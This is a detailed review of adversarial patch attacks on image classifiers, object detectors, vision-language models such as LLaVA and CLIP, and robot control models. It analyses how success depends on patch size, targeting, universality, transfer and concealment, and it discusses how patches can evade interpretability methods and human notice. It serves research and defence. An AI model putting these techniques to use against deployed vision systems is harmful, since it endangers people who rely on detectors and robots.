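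Hayes's numbers are not precise enough to rank the methods any more finely. His golf ball patch at 5% coverage succeeded on Inception v3 in 56.8% of cases with a threshold of 90%, and in 69.9% with a threshold of 99%. A stricter threshold can't raise the success rate of the same patch, so he presumably computed a new patch for each threshold, and the results varied by at least 13 points between patches. His 57.5% for LaVAN on Inception v3 is also well below the original 79%, although he reports having reproduced that result. He changed the step size and the stopping rule for his later experiments, and he used different images.

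Inception v3 is an old network, but researchers still use LaVAN to test defences for newer ones. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) tests a defence for vision transformers against LaVAN patches 40 to 50 pixels wide, which would cover 3.2% to 5% of a 224-pixel image. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) says it uses LaVAN partly because a patch covering as little as 1% of an image can reliably cause errors, but Karmon and colleagues' own success rates are all for patches covering about 2%.

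### Do the network's gradients point to the patch?

Karmon and colleagues tested the 2017 explanation that a patch works by being more salient than real objects. They adjusted the whole of each patched image in small gradient steps, either towards the original class or away from the target class, until the model's answer changed. They then looked for the 42-by-42-pixel square where the pixels had changed most.

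When LaVAN repaired 2,800 images that had universal patches in the bottom-right corner, the most-changed square rarely overlapped the patch. Ranked by largest single change, the top square overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases. Ranked by total change, it overlapped in less than 0.2% of cases for network-domain patches and about 5% for image-domain patches. A square placed at random would overlap a patch in that corner 2.7% of the time. In a picture of a sports car that the model classified as an iPod, the steps towards "sports car" sharpened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged.

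The patch still caused the wrong answer, since it was the only thing that had changed. The repair test finds the pixels that would most easily change the answer with the patch in place, and the easiest way to restore "sports car" may be to strengthen the evidence for the car. Other methods do locate patches. Hayes used guided backpropagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and discards negative signals along the way, and found dense clusters of influential pixels around the patch. His defence for VGG-19 masked those clusters and neutralised 98% of the targeted LaVAN patches that covered 2% of the image.

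Some methods find the altered region clearly better than others, even on the network that LaVAN attacked. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, altered a single region in each of 608 images to fool Inception v3, then compared three ways of finding that region. LIME, which changes parts of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, did best, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. Guided backpropagation averaged 2.06. Plain gradients came last at 2.58, but still did better than chance.

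An attacker can also design a patch to escape such methods. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the areas that support a prediction. On a VGG-19 network, 76% of the heatmap fell on an ordinary corner patch covering 8.2% of the image. When they added a penalty for appearing in the heatmap, the patch's share fell to 7%, and targeted success fell from nearly 100% to 78%.

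## How does success rise as the patch grows?

When only the patch's size changes, success usually follows an S-shaped curve. Tiny patches rarely work, success climbs steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and enlarging the patch further adds little. The size at which this climb happens varies widely between experiments. Universal patches against a ResNet-50 weakened quickly once they covered less than 9% of the image, whereas patches fitted to a single image fooled a ResNet-50 on 87% of images while covering only 2%.

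### Universal patches on a ResNet-50

The 2017 curves showed a single target class. In 2020, Fendley and colleagues studied patch size with 100 target classes drawn at random from ImageNet. They computed patches for each class with the 2017 method and tested them on 512 images, placing them upright at random positions. They attacked the same ResNet-50 they had used to compute the patches, a setup they describe as the best case for the attacker.

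Fendley and colleagues found that success fell steeply when the patch's side was less than 30% of the image's side (9% of its area), or 67 pixels in a 224-pixel image. This threshold isn't exactly comparable with the toaster patch's 10%, because it marks where a decline begins and isn't tied to a stated success rate. They also varied rotation and position, and concluded that size mattered most.

They then tried to enlarge the patch without hiding more of the scene. They let the optimisation choose each pixel's opacity as well as its colour, and added a penalty for opacity. They compared these semi-transparent patches with smaller opaque ones that had the same total opacity. For example, a patch covering 20% of the image at half opacity would be compared with an opaque patch covering 10%. The larger, fainter patches did as well or better. They were optimised for 1,200 steps and the opaque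 patches for only 500, but the opaque patches had already converged by that point. Spreading a pattern over a wider area therefore seems to help even when it hides no more of the picture.

### Training at one size and testing at another

An attacker who prints a patch doesn't know how large it will appear in the photograph. Fendley and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by training patches on a limited range of sizes, then testing them over the full range. Patches trained at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches trained at small sizes did when enlarged.

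Their explanation is that a large patch has many pixels, so the optimisation relies less on any one of them and produces broad patterns that still work at lower resolution. A patch trained at a small size has few pixels, and enlarging it adds no detail. An attacker who is unsure of the distance is therefore safer training the patch too large than too small.

The same effect complicates measurements made by resizing a finished patch, such as those of Kimhi and colleagues. Their results for the shrunken patches combine the effects of low coverage and of using a patch at a size it wasn't trained for.

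*Area is all you need* (Niederhut, 2023) varied training size and printed size separately in an experiment on the object detector YOLOv2. Niederhut computed one patch at 30% of the size of the box around a person and another at 20%, and had each printed on T-shirts at two sizes. A volunteer wore each shirt in a six-second video filmed from two metres away. Success is the share of about 200 video frames in which YOLOv2 found no person.

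| Size during training | Printed at 35 × 25 cm | Printed at 25 × 19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the person's box | 43% | 22% |
| 20% of the person's box | 0% | 2% |

The patch trained large lost half its success when printed at roughly half the area, while the patch trained small barely worked at either size and did no better when printed large. Neither printed area nor a match between training size and printed size explains these results alone. The patch trained small still lowered the detector's average confidence that a person was present, from 0.83 for a checkerboard shirt to 0.64 for the small print and 0.70 for the large one.

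Niederhut suggests that the optimisation may struggle to find useful gradients for very small patches. If so, the patch trained at a small size was a poor patch, and the experiment can't show how much a size mismatch reduces success. The experiment also used only one patch for each training size and one video for each shirt, and neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. As in the results of Fendley and colleagues, training at a large size worked better even for a small print.

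Niederhut also repeated a small pattern across an entire shirt, and success rose to 89%. So an attacker can cover more area by tiling a pattern, as long as the training includes the tiling.

### From 8 to 128 pixels

The widest published range of sizes comes from Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They trained an image-generating network, which they call a conditional GAN, to turn an ordinary seed picture into a patch for a chosen target class. Part of the training objective rewards the attack, and the rest keeps the patch close to the seed picture so that it looks natural. They report these results for a ResNet on ImageNet:

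| Patch side (pixels) | Coverage of a 224-pixel image | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 0.51% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 2.04% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 8.16% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 | 32.7% | 100% | 100% |

Untargeted and targeted success both rise most between 8 and 16 pixels. Untargeted success is close to its ceiling at 32 pixels, while targeted success reaches its ceiling by 64. Widening the patch from 64 to 128 pixels quadruples its area but barely changes either success rate.

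The shape of this curve is more reliable than its position. The 32-pixel row is identical to one that Kazoom and colleagues report elsewhere for patches placed at the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap, so the whole table is probably for that favourable placement. At random positions on a ResNet-50, untargeted success was 5.0% for a 32-pixel patch and 8.7% for a 64-pixel one. On another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, success at random positions fell from 29.5% to 14.6% when the patch grew from 32 to 64 pixels. A larger patch shouldn't do worse under the same conditions, so the results must vary a lot between training runs.

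It is also unclear how they measured success. Their appendix defines untargeted success as the share of all images that the model misclassifies. But the ResNet-50 got about 25% of the clean images wrong, so by that definition the 8-pixel patch, at 19.3%, would have improved the model's accuracy. The main text defines both measures differently.

### One to four patches the size of a token

Gu and colleagues instead increased the attacked area by adding patches of a fixed size. Each patch was 16 pixels wide and exactly covered one token. They compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-small, a vision transformer with a similar number of parameters, and trained both with the same settings for a fair comparison. They optimised image-specific, untargeted patches for 10,000 steps, keeping pixel values in the valid range.

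In the table below, the "if independent" columns show what would happen if every patch had its own separate chance of fooling the model. With a success rate of q for one patch, n independent patches would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Patches | Coverage | ResNet-50, measured | ResNet-50, if independent | DeiT-small, measured | DeiT-small, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
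| 2 | 1.02% | 59.3% | 51.8% | 95.4% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 1.53% | 77.1% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 2.04% | 87.2% | 76.8% | 100% | 97.8% |

The measured rates are higher than independent patches could achieve, by 7.5 to 10.5 points on the ResNet-50. Two patches can evidently succeed together on an image where each would fail alone. One would expect this if each patch pushes the scores part of the way towards a wrong class and the pushes add up.

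The true effect of combining patches is probably larger than the table indicates. Some images are easier to attack than others, so a second independent patch would often succeed only on images the first had already fooled. Together, independent patches would then fool the ResNet-50 on fewer than 51.8% of images. The smaller ResNet-18 shows the same pattern, with measured rates of 39.4%, 73.8%, 90.0% and 96.1%, compared with 63.3%, 77.7% and 86.5% for two, three and four independent patches.

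Each extra patch adds less than the one before. On the ResNet-50, the first patch fooled 31% of images, and the next three added 29, 18 and 10 percentage points. These measurements therefore cover the middle and top of the S-curve, and its slow start must lie below 0.5% coverage. Gu and colleagues also tested single patches of increasing size, and success rose with size until both models failed on every image.

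A convolutional network reaches that point at about 3% coverage when the attacker can also choose among positions. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) computed patches of this size at five random positions in each of 5,000 ImageNet images and kept the most effective patch for each image. The ResNet-50 then misclassified 99.9% of the images, including those it would have got wrong without a patch.

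The results of Gu and colleagues are another reason to doubt the lower rows of the conditional-GAN table. In that table, a 16-pixel patch that had to look natural supposedly fooled a ResNet on 80% of images. Gu and colleagues' patch was the same size, could take any colours and was fitted to each image over 10,000 steps, yet it succeeded on 31%. The GAN patch's better placement and the different training of the two networks may explain part of the gap, but the gap is very large.

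### Why the curve is S-shaped

The structure of a convolutional network explains much of this behaviour. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one part of the image. The network averages the 49 cells, and a linear layer turns the average into logits.

Because both steps are linear, their order doesn't matter. Xiang and colleagues use this fact to apply the linear layer to each cell separately, which gives every cell its own "local" logits. If l_i,y is the local logit of class y in cell i, then the network's logit for that class is

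l_y = (1/49) Σ_i l_i,y

Let M be the margin by which the right class leads a wrong one in an image without a patch. Suppose a patch alters k of the 49 cells, and in each of them shifts the difference between the two classes by Δ in favour of the wrong class. The margin then becomes

M − (k/49)·Δ

and the wrong class overtakes the right one when

Δ > (49/k)·M

A patch that alters few cells must therefore change each one by far more than the margin. With a margin of 5, a single altered cell must change by 245, four cells by about 61 each, and ten cells by 24.5 each.

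Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 2.04% of the image. If a patch affected only the cells it covers, k/49 would equal its coverage c, written as a fraction, and the attack would succeed on every image for which

M < c·Δ

If the best pattern the attacker can find produces a maximum shift of Δ per cell, the success rate at coverage c is the share of images whose margin is below c·Δ. Most images have a margin near a typical value, with fewer at either extreme. As the patch grows, it first overcomes the few images with small margins, then the many with typical margins, and finally the few with large margins. The success rate therefore follows an S-curve as coverage increases.

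As a hypothetical example, let the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and let Δ be 120:

| Coverage | Largest margin the patch can overcome | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3 | 7% |
| 5% | 6 | 50% |
| 7.5% | 9 | 93% |
| 10% | 12 | 99.9% |

Doubling coverage from 2.5% to 5% raises success by 43 points, whereas going from 7.5% to 10% adds only 7. A stronger attack, with a larger Δ, moves the curve towards smaller patches without changing its basic shape. An image-specific patch has this advantage because it needs to produce its shift in only one image.

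The main simplification is the assumption that a patch affects only the cells it covers. But each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere can have some effect on every cell. The effect fades quickly with distance from the patch. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of cells whose local prediction was wrong from 59.9% to 84.4%. That is about 12 more wrong cells, although the patch covers an area equal to only one and a half cells.

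Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) took this spread into account in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. They measured how far a pixel's influence reaches in a ResNet-50 and derived how strongly a universal patch must alter the most affected cell. For a patch covering 5% of the image, the change had to be at least 2.2 times the average length of a clean cell's feature vector (the list of numbers the cell holds). The bound held for 99.2% of the images they tested. Their formula implies that the patch has the same total effect as one that alters about 16 of the 49 cells equally.

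With 12 to 16 cells affected, the required shift per cell is about three or four times the margin, instead of 20 or 30 times, which helps to explain how such small patches can succeed. Success still follows an S-curve after this correction, because in Yu and colleagues' approximation each additional pixel of the patch contributes to the surrounding cells, so the total push grows with area.

A larger patch also hides more of the object and has room for more elaborate patterns. Both effects make success rise more steeply with patch size than in the simple averaging model, which leaves them out.

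The argument also applies less well to vision transformers such as DeiT. Their attention weights depend on the image, so a patch can increase its own weight as well as change the content it contributes. Gu and colleagues found that attention shifted towards the adversarial patch, which fits the higher success rate of single-token patches against DeiT-small.

### Why targeted success lags behind

The targeted curve can never rise above the untargeted one, because a targeted success is also an untargeted success as long as the target isn't the right class. It is often much lower because the patch has to raise one particular class's score above all the others, and that score may start far behind. An untargeted attack only has to raise the score of whichever of the 999 wrong classes is easiest to reach.

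Suppose the model gives a photograph of a Labrador logits of 12 for "Labrador", 10 for "golden retriever" and 0 for "toaster". With the maximum shift of 120 used above, a patch would need to cover 1.7% of the image to overcome the margin of 2 and produce "golden retriever", and 10% to overcome the margin of 12 and produce "toaster".

Targeted attacks trail untargeted ones most when the patch is small. With one 16-pixel patch and a random target for each image, Gu and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 7.4% on ResNet-50 and 24.9% on DeiT-small, compared with untargeted rates of 30.6% and 61.5%. In the conditional-GAN results, the gap is about 14 points at 8 pixels, 13 at 16 and 4 at 32. It disappears at 64 pixels, where the patch is large enough to overcome nearly every margin.

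Targeted success also lags more for some target classes than for others. When Fendley and colleagues trained and tested patches at random positions, success averaged 95% for the 15 easiest target classes and 35% for the 15 hardest. "Banjo" reached 98% and "alp" 6%. They suggest that the size, uniformity or flexibility of the real objects might explain the differences, but they didn't test this. A curve that averages over many targets therefore rises more gradually than the curve for a typical single target, because success for the easy classes levels off at patch sizes where success for the hard ones has barely begun to rise.

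### Size curves for newer models

Recent studies have extended these measurements to models that combine images and text. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, attacked CLIP, a model from 2021 that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They also attacked BLIP-2, which writes captions, and LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images. After adapting all three models to synthetic infrared-style pictures, they computed a grey-scale patch for each image to make the model report a giraffe. The attacks were white-box, and success was as follows:

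| Model and task | About 3% coverage | About 5% coverage | About 7% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classification | 92.7% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| BLIP-2, captions | 76.7% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes-or-no question | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As a control, Hu and colleagues pasted in unoptimised grey patches of about 5%, and these never made a model output "giraffe". At 3%, all three models are already on the upper part of the curve. The rise for CLIP from 3% to 7% is slight, amounting to seven of the 165 test images. Success against BLIP-2 rose more with size, perhaps because the model had to write the word "giraffe" in a free caption instead of choosing it from a list. Each patch was fitted to a single image, so the results are consistent with the low thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, but they don't establish how large a universal patch against CLIP would have to be.

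An attacker who can't see inside such a model also gains from a larger area. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each image into 49 tiles and altered up to four of them, relying only on the model's text output. They changed each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, so the altered tiles were much weaker than ordinary patches. On a classification task, the similarity between LLaVA-1.5's answer and the attacker's chosen text rose from 0.63 with one tile to 0.76, 0.86 and 0.88 with two, three and four. The last increase is small partly because the attack stops once the similarity passes 0.8.

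When Liang and colleagues tested patches at four sizes on models that locate objects, success generally increased with size but sometimes dipped from one size to the next. They used grey control patches to determine which images to count. Larger control patches may leave an easier or harder set of images, which could explain some of the dips.

For ordinary object detectors, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) compares patches covering 3.7% and 14.8% of the image. The larger patch raised success from 48% to 71% on YOLO and from 66% to 80% on Faster R-CNN. But an attack that started with a small patch and enlarged it only as needed reached 78% on YOLO with 8.3% coverage and 90% on Faster R-CNN with 0.9%. Choosing the size for each image was more effective than using the largest patch on every image.

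Some of the clearest S-curves come from models that control robots from camera images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a white-box attack on the robot model OpenVLA whose success rate was modest up to 1% coverage, then rose to 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% beyond that. Results varied most between random seeds at 2% to 3% coverage. The averaging model predicts this, because on the steep part of the curve a slightly stronger pattern overcomes many more margins.

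Attack success can rise sharply over a very small range of patch sizes. In *TAPDreamer* (2026), a different robot model completed 65.6% of its simulated tasks with a patch covering 3.35% of the image, but only 3.85% with one covering 3.96%. For a square patch, that increase adds about 9% to the side length. With random patches of the same two sizes, the robot completed 90.8% and 89.25% of its tasks, so hiding more of the scene can't explain the drop. Errors can build up over the many decisions a robot makes during a task, which may make the curve steeper than it would be for single images.

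Success rises more gradually for universal patches that must transfer to another model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches computed on one robot model and tested on a related one. The robot completed 80% of its tasks with a patch covering 3% of the image, 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%. A pattern fitted to one model produces a weaker and less predictable shift in another, so extra area keeps helping at sizes where a white-box attack would already have stopped improving.

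## Why do some attacks need a tenth of the image and others less than a hundredth?

The smallest patches work because the attacker computes each one for a single image and position, has full access to the model, and accepts any wrong answer. The toaster patch of 2017 had to produce one chosen class in any picture, at any position and at many sizes and angles, and it needed about 10% of the image. Each added requirement weakens the pattern or gives it a larger margin to overcome, and the attacker can compensate with a larger patch. Some requirements are much harder to meet than others. At 5% coverage, targeted success was about ten times lower on models the attacker hadn't used, whereas patches covering 2% have worked on many images when the attacker had the model.

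### How a demand turns into area

Let s stand for one situation, meaning a particular image with the patch at a particular position and angle. Let f(p, s) be how far a pattern p moves the model's scores towards the attacker's goal in that situation. An attacker who knows s can choose the best p for it, while an attacker who doesn't must choose one p for every s. On average over situations,

max_p E_s[ f(p, s) ] ≤ E_s[ max_p f(p, s) ]

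because a pattern tailored to a situation moves the scores at least as far there as a compromise does. The inequality gives the direction of the effect, but only experiments can show its size.

Requiring the patch to look innocent rules out some patterns, and the strongest one left may be weaker than the strongest overall. Requiring a particular target class leaves every pattern available but usually increases the margin. An attacker without access to the model has to maximise f for a different model and hope that the pattern also works on the model under attack.

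In the averaging model of the previous section, a patch that covers a fraction c of the image and shifts each covered cell by Δ overcomes a margin M when c is greater than M/Δ. The example there had a margin of 6 and a shift of 120, so the patch had to cover 5% of the image. If the patch must work on every image and the shift drops to 60, it needs 10%. If the attacker also wants a class with a margin of 18, it needs 30%. These increases in required area multiply in this model, so a few moderate demands can explain a tenfold difference.

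### One image or every image

Gu and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 30.6% of the time with 16-pixel patches, each fitted to one image. They chose an image-specific white-box attack because, they write, universal and black-box attacks rarely succeed on such a small area. They give no figures for universal patches, but they did test image-specific patches on other images. On a ResNet-18, success fell from 39.4% to 3.4%. A larger area wasn't enough to make the patches universal, since even those 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, fooled that model on only 10.6% of other images.

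This test exaggerates how much success a patch loses by having to work on any image, because each of those patches was trained for only one. In Hayes's fairer comparison, where patches covered 2% of the image, image-specific patches had success rates 16 to 45 percentage points higher than universal ones, although the two kinds also had different targets and training procedures.

A better way of computing the pattern can close much of that gap. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), Doan, Xue and colleagues trained an image-generating network to produce universal patches instead of adjusting the pixels directly. They attacked Inception v3 with patches covering 2% of the image, using the same 14 target classes as LaVAN. The classifier ranked the target class first in 98.1% of cases, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN's in-range patches,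 and gave it at least 90% confidence in 72.9%, compared with 28.3%. They tested on only 100 images, and may have computed the patches on the same 100, as they did in the first tests of their other patches. Still, the result suggests that universality alone doesn't require a patch to cover a tenth of the image.

### One position or all of them

An image-specific patch usually depends on its exact position. When Gu and colleagues shifted their 16-pixel patches by one pixel, success on the ResNet-50 fell to less than 0.1%. As in the tests on other images, these patches had not been trained for the change. Pavlitskaya and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison with such training, using patches against object detectors. At the same patch size, success was 23 points lower when they trained the patch for random positions instead of the centre.

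In *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, Wang and Wang (2023) fitted each patch to one image but trained it to work at many positions. At every training step, their method, VRAP, searches nearby positions for the one where the patch works worst, then improves the patch there. With their largest patches and the largest permitted pixel changes, untargeted success was above 90% on all four convolutional classifiers they tested. They then moved each patch across its image in steps of five pixels. It worked at nearly all positions on VGG-16 and at around 80% of them on the other three models. The success rates come from 1,000 images and the position results from 100, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how much success drops when the patch moves.

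Position can have almost no effect on the success of universal patches that cover 10% to 20% of the image. Doan and colleagues computed such a patch for the lower right corner and tried it at nine positions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The targeted success rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5%.

The effect of rotation is harder to isolate because Pintor and colleagues rotated and shifted their patches in the same training runs, and Brown and colleagues varied the size as well. A clean test would compare two patches of equal area that differ only in the range of angles used to train them.

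### Any wrong class or a chosen one

Gu and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack's goal by keeping the model and patch size the same. Requiring a random target class for each image cut success on the ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 7.4%.

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) compared how much of the image targeted and untargeted attacks need to alter. Its program cuts a square from a picture in a texture dictionary, which has 30 pictures for each ImageNet class, and pastes it into the image. The program learns from the model's output scores which texture and position to use, and can add more squares until the attack succeeds. Both kinds of attack succeeded on more than 99% of images, but untargeted attacks altered about 3% of the image on average and targeted ones about 10%. This threefold difference is approximate because the number and size of the squares can differ between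 the two kinds of attack.

Plain patches illustrate why an attack needs a larger patch to produce a chosen class than to produce any wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that single-coloured rectangles could make a model misclassify an image but rarely made it output a chosen class, even when they covered more than 70% of the image. A grey rectangle removes evidence for the right class, and some other class may then score highest. To make the model output a chosen class such as "lionfish", the patch has to add evidence for that class, which requires pixels with the right pattern.

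*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used one method for two kinds of patch attack. The method makes random changes to a patch and keeps those that improve the model's scores for the attacker. For image-specific, untargeted attacks, the researchers used patches of 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and reported very high success rates. For universal, targeted attacks at random positions, they used patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and variants of the method succeeded about 64% to 73% of the time on a VGG network. The two attacks differed in the attacker's goal, the range of images and the range of positions, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the sixfold difference in area. The researchers also chose both sizes in advance and did not measure the smallest patch that would work.

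### A model the attacker has never used

The ImageNet-Patch experiment by Pintor and colleagues gives the broadest evidence on transfer. They computed their ten 50-pixel patches, with targets such as "banana", "electric guitar" and "soap dispenser", on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. They pasted every patch into the same 5,000 test images with random shifts and rotations, then ran the resulting 50,000 images through 127 ImageNet models. They published detailed figures for 15 models in five groups of three, and the table shows the average for each group.

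| Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Targeted success | Target among top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% | 79.3% |
| Unseen, standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% | 35.0% |
| Unseen, adversarially trained | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Unseen, trained or designed to withstand image changes | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% | 24.8% |
| Unseen, trained on more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% | 31.5% |

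Targeted success averaged 43% on the three known models and 4% on the twelve unseen ones, where it never exceeded 10.6%. The patches, their size and the test images were the same throughout, so the gap is a good measure of how much success drops when a patch is transferred to unseen models. However, two of the known models, AlexNet, which dates from 2012, and SqueezeNet, which was built to be very small, may be easier to fool than most of the unseen networks.

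The last column suggests that part of the pattern's effect carries over. On the unseen models with standard training, the target class was among the top ten in 35% of images, compared with about 1% for a random class. The patch raises the target's score, but not enough to make it the top prediction. A larger patch should help, which may be why universal patches that have to transfer are usually large. Yang and colleagues interpret the 2017 curves the same way, noting that a patch computed on four networks didn't fool the fifth at a high rate when it covered less than 10% of the image.

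The adversarially trained models behaved differently. The patches lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, equivalent to an untargeted success rate of 21% to 28%. But the models output the target class for at most 0.5% of images and rarely ranked it in their top ten. Their designers had trained them against faint changes spread over the whole image, not against patches. This training evidently made them unresponsive to a pattern computed on ordinary networks. They might still be vulnerable to a patch computed on them directly, and Pintor and colleagues warn that tests with ready-made patches give only an approximate measure of robustness.

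Some of the lost accuracy must come from covering the picture, since the patches were placed near the middle. As a control, Pintor and colleagues also tested the 127 models with random patches. Accuracy with a random patch rose with clean accuracy, almost along a straight line. With the computed patches, the models scattered more widely around the line, and the adversarially trained ones kept more of their accuracy than the line predicted. The control confirms that the computed pattern matters, but the plots don't show how much of each model's error came from the pattern and how much from covering the picture.

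Training on more data gave mixed results. Two of the three models trained this way lost only 6 to 9 points of accuracy, while the third lost 23. Training or designing a model to withstand ordinary image changes was even less reliable. The accuracy of one network built to be less sensitive to shifts dropped from 56.6% to 19.1%, almost as far as AlexNet's.

Untargeted attacks transfer to other models more easily than targeted ones, but they still succeed far less often than white-box attacks. The image-specific 16-pixel patches of Gu and colleagues fooled other models at most 2.2% of the time. Doan and colleagues used much larger universal patches, covering 10% to 20% of the image. A patch made using a WideResNet-50 caused errors in other networks more than 60% of the time, but one made using SqueezeNet caused errors in the WideResNet-50 only 36% of the time. The 36% is weak because, in their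 control test, pictures of random flowers covering about 20% of the image gave error rates of 25% to 30%. Those rates include the 21% or 22% of images that the model got wrong without a patch.

An attacker who lacks the model's internals but can query it is much better off than one who can't query it. The methods of Yang and colleagues and of Croce and colleagues use only the model's output scores. *IAP* also describes a version that starts a patch on a ResNet-50 and refines it with at most 12,000 queries to the target. At 14% coverage, this version fooled five other convolutional networks on 89% to 97% of images. The need for a large patch therefore comes from having no feedback from the target model, which is usually the case for an attacker using a printed sticker.

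### Looking innocuous

An attacker can hide a patch by keeping its pixels close to those of the original image, or disguise it as an ordinary object, but both methods restrict its pattern.

Gu and colleagues tested the first approach on the models they had already attacked with unrestricted patches, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a 16-pixel patch, success on the ResNet-50 fell to 2.9%. A 32-pixel patch, which has four times the area and covers 2% of the image, didn't make up for the limit on pixel changes. It succeeded 20.9% of the time, while four separate unrestricted patches with the same total area reached 87.2%. The restricted attack reached 98.3% only with a 112-pixel patch, which covers 25% of the image.

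The VRAP patches of Wang and Wang take the second approach. Each starts as a real picture, such as a logo or a scrawl, and the program may change its pixels only slightly. Larger patches and larger permitted changes both raised untargeted success. On VGG-16, the largest patches succeeded on more than 95% of images when pixels could change by up to 8 steps, and on 100% when they could change by up to 16. As a control, Wang and Wang counted a success only if the model was still right with the original picture in the same place.

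Wang and Wang give the size of those patches as 0.3 but don't say whether this is a fraction of the image's side or of its area. A fraction of the side would make the patches 67 pixels wide, covering 9% of the image, while a fraction of the area would make them 123 pixels wide, covering 30%. Wang and Wang also report that testing all positions in steps of five pixels took thousands of predictions per image. A 67-pixel patch has about 960 such positions and a 123-pixel patch about 400, so the side fraction fits better, though 960 is still short of thousands.

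For universal patches, the best comparison comes from Doan and colleagues. They trained an image-generating network on 945 pictures of flowers, then searched its possible outputs for one that fooled the classifier. The search never altered the network, so every candidate still looked like a flower. The resulting patches, called TnTs, covered 10% to 20% of the image and reached 94% to 95% targeted success on the 50,000 validation images. Success was high only above roughly 10% coverage. When the researchers stopped requiring a natural look and let the training alter the network as well, the patches no longer looked natural, but they reached nearly 100% on VGG-16 at about 5% coverage. The natural-looking patches therefore needed roughly twice the area, though their appearance may not account for the whole difference, because the program could also adjust more in the second version.

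The flowers needed much less area than the disguised toaster patch of 2017, which covered about 35% of the image according to Karmon and colleagues. In a survey of 250 people, 90% voted that the flower patches looked natural, compared with 12% for patches made by the 2017 method and 0.4% for LaVAN's. But participants judged the patches in isolation, and a natural-looking flower may still attract attention when it fills a tenth of a street scene.

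The attack in *IAP* makes a patch that people can hardly see. For each image, it looks for a region that matters to the model's prediction and has a busy texture, where people notice changes less. It modifies the existing pixels, changing all three colour channels of a pixel by the same amount, which is meant to preserve the basic colour. In a study with 28 participants, people identified the altered image 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 94.5% for patches whose pixels could change by up to 16 steps.

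The standard IAP patch is 84 pixels wide and covers 14% of the image, but the attack can work with a smaller patch. *IAP* gives these results for a Swin Transformer Base with "toaster" as the target. Structural similarity compares the patched region with the original, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

| Coverage | Targeted success | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.64 |
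| 4% | 90.7% | 0.78 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.85 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.92 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.97 |

The attacker uses a larger patch mainly to hide the change. Enlarging the patch from 4% to 14% of the image adds less than nine points of success, but it makes the change much harder to see because the attack can spread it over more pixels. At 14%, a standard update rule without the colour restriction succeeded every time, but similarity fell to 0.13. Concealment reduced success by only 0.6 points at that size, though it would probably reduce it more on a small patch.

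An attacker can partly make up for a smaller patch with more computing time. With 6% coverage, success rose from 86.0% after 500 steps to 98.6% after 3,500, though similarity fell slightly. These patches are all image-specific and placed at a position the attacker chose, so they don't show that a universal patch could be equally hard to see.

### Coverage and success across studies

The table lists results from this section and earlier ones in rough order of coverage. "Known" means the attacker had access to the model's internals, and "queried" means the attacker saw only its output scores.

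| Study | Coverage | What the patch had to do | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 0.5% | one image, one position | known | untargeted 30.6%, targeted 7.4% |
| Karmon and colleagues | 2% | many images, tested in a corner | known | targeted 74.1% |
| Doan and colleagues, no disguise | 2% | many images | known | targeted 98.1% |
| *IAP* | 2% | one image, chosen position, hard to see | known | targeted 72.2% |
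| Gu and colleagues, faint changes | 2% | one image, one position, hard to see | known | untargeted 20.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | about 3% | one image, chosen positions | queried | untargeted over 99% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 5% | many images, positions and angles | known | targeted 43% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 5% | many images, positions and angles | unseen | targeted 4% |
| Croce and colleagues | 5% | many images, random positions | queried | targeted about 64% to 73% |
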